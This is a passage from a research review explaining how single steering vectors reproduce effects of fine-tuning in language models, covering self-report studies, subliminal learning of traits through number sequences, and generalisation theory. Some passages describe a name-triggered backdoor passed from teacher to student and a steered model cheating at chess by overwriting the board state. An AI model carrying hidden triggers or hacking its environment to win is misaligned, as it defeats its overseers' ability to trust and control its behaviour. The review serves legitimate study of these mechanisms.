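The vector account affects how far those concerns extend. Gemma had already learned a great deal about Tokyo, so training only had to connect a codename to it. Piecing together a dangerous fact that developers had removed from the data would be harder, because the model might have no complete concept for a vector to activate. The function 3x + 2 is perhaps an intermediate case. Gemma had surely learned multiplication and addition, but it may not have already had a representation of this particular combination,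 and a single vector was still enough.

The account also doesn't explain the inference itself. One distance, such as 7,800 km from Sydney, fits every place on a circle around that city. A second distance leaves at most two possible points, and a third usually identifies the right one. Something has to combine these distances, but the finished vector contains only the result.

Gradient descent makes a small correction to the vector after each batch of training examples. A correction that helps with only one distance will often conflict with the next correction, while those that make the codename work more like "Tokyo" help with every distance and can build up. This explanation is plausible but not established. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, offer a more formal theory, in which models generalise from new facts by learning to associate concepts.

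If something like this is right, training combines the clues over thousands of steps, and the model doesn't need to work through the distances again when someone asks for the city's name. That agrees with Evans's remark about reasoning during training, and with what Treutlein and colleagues had suspected of their own models. Wang and colleagues identified a form in which a model can store such a conclusion, but they studied the finished vectors, not how training produced them.

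## Later tests: what one vector reproduces and what it misses

Wang and colleagues presented their paper at a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. Evans included it in his primer's reading list, alongside the studies it reinterprets. Other researchers adopted its methods, including Betley and Evans, who later trained vectors the same way to test how much a single vector can do.

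### Insecure code and a word game

Wang and colleagues had used only two tasks from Betley's study, risky choices and the risk backdoor. Bozoukov and colleagues repeated the test on risky choices and added insecure code and the game Make Me Say, with "ring" and "spring" as the secret words. They used Gemma 2 9B for risky choices, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model for insecure code, and Gemma 2 27B for the game.

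In each case they trained a rank-1 adapter on one layer's down-projection, extracted a vector from it using Wang's principal-component method, and trained another vector directly. The scores below are the share of the model's answers about itself that counted as self-aware.

| | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
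| LoRA, rank 1, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Extracted vector | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The directly trained vectors did at least as well as the rank-1 adapters, and the extracted ones came close. A rank-1 adapter already fixes the direction of the addition, so the extracted vectors show only that its size and sign don't need to vary. The directly trained vectors are better evidence, but on the game they did slightly worse than LoRA applied to all layers. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that the game is more complex than the other tasks.

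The game is also relevant to the disagreement between Evans and the commenter who attributed self-reports to characters in the original training data. One vector reproduces most of the self-reports even for this game, which Evans presumed to be very rare in that data. But the model may not need a concept of the game to answer the questions. One question lists ten words and asks which one the model wants the user to say. Others ask for a dictionary definition of the word or a film title that contains it. A vector that only pushed the model toward the word "ring" could do well on all these questions.

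Bozoukov and colleagues also asked whether different tasks share a direction for self-awareness. They trained copies of the Qwen model on risk and on insecure code and compared the resulting vectors, whose cosine similarities ranged from -0.27 to 0.19. These low similarities are only weak evidence that the vectors do different things, because Wang and colleagues had found little similarity even between vectors trained on the same function.

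Swapping the vectors is a better test. With a risk vector, only 18% to 22% of the model's answers about its code counted as self-aware, and with a code vector, only 10% or 11% of its answers about risk did. This fits the deflationary account, in which a vector for risk would not be expected to make a model call its code insecure. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that models may be adopting separate "self-aware personas" rather than developing a unified awareness. They describe self-awareness as a linear feature of each domain, but that may not hold for every kind of self-report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that noticing an injected vector did not reduce to one linear direction, because for 23.3% of pairs of readily detected concepts, the model noticed the difference between their vectors whether the researchers added or subtracted it.

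### A love of cats, passed on through numbers

In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's output that has no apparent connection to the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) argues that a steering vector causes most of the effect. Two of its authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, also worked on the 2025 paper by Wang, Engels and colleagues.

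In the main experiment, they instructed Qwen2.5-7B to love cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that might refer to cats and used LoRA to fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The original model named the cat as its favourite animal 2% of the time, while the fine-tuned copies did so 67.7% of the time, averaged over six runs.

Blank and colleagues define two vectors, both averaged over number prompts x:

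v_teacher = average of h(cat instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x)

v_student = average of h_student(neutral instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x)

Here h is the original model's activations and h_student is the student's. The teacher vector is the change that the instruction makes, and the student vector is the change that fine-tuning makes. As training went on, the student vector pointed increasingly in the direction of the teacher vector. For students trained on ordinary numbers, the similarity between the two vectors stayed at about 0.1.

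The researchers then tested whether each vector was sufficient and whether it was necessary. Adding the student vector to the original model made it favour cats without fine-tuning. Resetting the student's activations along that vector to the original model's values removed more than half of the preference. When they steered the original model with the teacher vector instead of an instruction, the numbers it produced still passed on the trait. When they kept the instruction but removed the vector, the student picked up almost none of the trait.

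An instruction to love cats is perhaps an easy case because it names the concept directly. Blank and colleagues therefore fine-tuned another teacher on 400 questions and answers that expressed the preference. Its students developed a weaker preference for cats, 19.2% after nine passes through the data. Adding the student vector to the original model produced 58% of this preference, and removing the vector from the student eliminated over 80% of it.

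"A single vector" means something looser here than in the 2025 paper. Wang and colleagues added each vector at one layer. In the main tests on Qwen, Blank and colleagues took the student vector from layer 10 and added it at every layer, and they chose layers and strengths separately for different experiments.

Their most useful result for the steering-vector account is that some traits did not transfer. For four of the 16 animals, including giraffes and frogs, steering with the teacher vector never produced the preference, and students did not learn it either. When the researchers steered teachers with random vectors, the students still learned the direction, but no recognisable trait came with it. So training can install a vector whether or not it has a meaning in the model, but the vector affects other topics only if the model already uses that direction for something. Wang and colleagues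 had assumed this in their hypothesis, but had not tested vectors without a meaning.

### How the vector gets into the student

A vector that makes a model favour cats also slightly shifts its choice of numbers, in ways peculiar to that model. Adding the teacher vector to the original model made the teacher's numbers easier to predict, about a third as much as the cat instruction did. Training on the numbers therefore pushes the student towards the vector. Blank and colleagues compared the gradients on the teacher's numbers with those on ordinary numbers and found a small but consistent pull in that direction. This is some direct evidence that many small corrections can add up to a concept that no single example contains, although the training data here came from a model that already had the trait.

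Whether the trait transfers can depend on the optimiser. Plain gradient descent, which uses one step size for all parameters, failed to transfer the trait even when it fitted the data about as well as Adam, a standard optimiser that scales the step for each parameter separately. Adam succeeded. The researchers trace the failure to a small fraction of LoRA parameters whose very large gradients dominate the rest. They mention that another group got plain gradient descent to work by tuning its settings, but they could not reproduce that result.

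Low-rank training also mattered. When they trained all of the weights instead of a LoRA adapter, three models showed no subliminal learning, and students of steered teachers learned the steering vectors less reliably. Wang and colleagues used LoRA for all their fine-tuning, so their 2025 finding may not extend to full fine-tuning, where out-of-context reasoning might depend less on a constant vector or arise in some other way.

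Blank and colleagues write that they "do not claim that subliminal learning is exhaustively explained" by the vector. In Qwen, adding the vector did not fully reproduce the student models' preference for cats, and removing it did not fully eliminate that preference.

### A skill the model did not have

Cats and risk are familiar concepts, but *Beyond Owls* (2026), by Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues including Betley and Evans, uses a task that no model could have encountered before. The researchers built a small neural network with random weights that turns four whole numbers between -50 and 50 into four others. They then trained a teacher model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to predict the network's outputs, which it needed 50,000 examples to learn well. Finally, they trained a student only on the teacher's word lists and answers to general instructions, with digits and task-related words filtered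 out.

For comparison, they followed Wang's method and trained a vector directly on the task, adding it at one layer and only at the last token of the prompt. They scored each model by R², which is 1 minus the squared error divided by the squared error of always giving the average answer, so a perfect model scores 1 and one that does no better than the average scores 0. The best linear formula reached 0.27.

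They also tested letter counting, which the original model could already do, though badly. It correctly counted a specified letter in a list of 11 to 13 words 27.3% of the time.

| | Trained vector | Subliminal student | Fine-tuned teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network, whole numbers (R²) | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Random network, half-integers (R²) | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Random network, numbers written as words (R²) | -0.13 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
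| Letter counting, 0 to 10 letters | 48.8% | 59.8% | 95.2% |

The vector matched the student on the random network when the inputs were like those in its training data. It did much worse when the researchers added 0.5 to every input or spelled the numbers out. In letter counting, it fell short of the best student. When the true count was between 11 and 15, higher than any in training, the vector scored 0%, compared with 11.1% for that student.

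Dubiński and colleagues compared the vector with the student because they wanted to know whether subliminal learning amounts to learning a steering vector. The 2025 finding is about whether a vector can replace direct fine-tuning, so the teacher is the closer comparison. The vector falls far short of the teacher even on familiar inputs, with 0.39 against 0.92 and 48.8% against 95.2%.

Some of this gap may arise because the vector acted at a single layer, while the teacher's adapter could change attention throughout the model. The comparison does not include a LoRA adapter on that same layer, Wang's usual baseline, which would have separated this effect from the effect of the vector being constant.

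Still, the shortfall would be expected if a vector works by activating a concept the model already has, since nothing in Qwen's earlier training corresponded to this network. Letter counting is a less extreme case because the model already had a weak ability to do it, which the vector improved by about 21 percentage points.

The hypothesis explains the vector's partial success less well. An R² of 0.39 is higher than any linear formula achieves, so the vector made the existing layers imitate part of the network's nonlinear behaviour. Perhaps it did so by using operations the model already had to produce a rough approximation that depended on how the inputs were written. Dubiński and colleagues tested vectors on only one of the three random networks, the one on which subliminal learning had worked best.

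These two tasks show how far a vector can replace fine-tuning when the model must learn something new. They don't test out-of-context reasoning in the sense of naming a city or defining a function, because neither asks the model to describe what it has learned.

### French for women's names

The same researchers found further support for Wang's most surprising result, that a constant vector can produce a behaviour that depends on a trigger. To make one version of the teacher answer in French when the prompt contains a female name and in English otherwise, they added a steering vector to Qwen3.5-9B at the last token of every prompt. They then fine-tuned a student on 4.5 million number sequences from this teacher.

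At the end of training, the student answered in French on 8.5% of prompts with female names from the original data and 8.2% of those with new female names. It never did so for prompts with male names or no name. These rates are low, and were higher at an earlier checkpoint (17% for the original names). But the student's only source for the rule was a teacher with a constant vector, so that vector must have made the teacher's behaviour depend on the name. The trigger is also a category of names rather than one fixed string, and the model presumably knew that category already. Dubiński and colleagues did not test whether the models could report the backdoor, which Wang's models had failed to do.

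A vector can also bring out fairly elaborate behaviour if the model is already inclined to it. In a chess environment where a model can win only by cheating, the original Qwen3.6-27B tried to hack the game in 10.9% of episodes. With one optimised vector added, it tried in nearly all of them and won 90.6% of its games, for example by overwriting the board state.

### Does narrow training data produce the constant shift?

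Wang's training sets were very uniform. In the risk experiment, every example rewarded the risky option, so a constant push towards risk always helped. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. The models' activations on the first few tokens of unrelated web text had shifted in directions that revealed the subject of the training. They suggest that uniform training data causes such shifts.

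To see what the shift did, Minder and colleagues reset the activations along it to their original values in three models trained on false facts. All three got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect from overfitting. Mixing in one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents greatly reduced the shift. This also weakened the false beliefs in a Llama model, but much less so in Qwen and Gemma models, so learning the facts did not seem to depend on a strong constant shift in those two. They also found little or no trace of this kind after broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chatbot. Nobody has yet reported repeating Wang's experiments with ordinary text mixed in, which would show whether out-of-context reasoning still occurs when the constant vector shrinks.

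### A different account of generalisation

Huang and colleagues studied the training process instead of the finished model. They trained five language models on where invented people live, but stated the language spoken for only a fifth of those people. The models inferred the rest, for example that someone who lives in Paris speaks French. They also learned arbitrary pairings, such as living in a certain place and programming in Java, and applied them to new people, though less reliably. The same tendency to associate facts can therefore produce both sound and false inferences.

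To explain this, Huang and colleagues analysed a model with one attention layer. They proved that when training adjusts two matrices that the model multiplies together, gradient descent favours a product with a small nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. This favours simple patterns. Take a table with a row for each of two people and columns for "lives in Paris" and "speaks French", where the only unknown entry is whether the second person speaks French:

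| | Lives in Paris | Speaks French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | ? |

Filling the gap with 1 gives a nuclear norm of 2, while 0 gives about 2.24, so training that minimises this norm fills in 1 and the model generalises. If training adjusts the product directly as one matrix, it instead minimises the sum of the squared entries, which is smaller with 0, so the model only memorises.

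LoRA also trains two matrices and multiplies them, so a similar preference might help to explain why Wang's adapters learned something simple. But a steering vector trained on its own doesn't involve multiplying two trained matrices, and it generalised just as well. The theory also relies on examples that state both the fact and its implication, as Alice's row does, but Treutlein's models were never trained on an example that went from distances to the name of a city.
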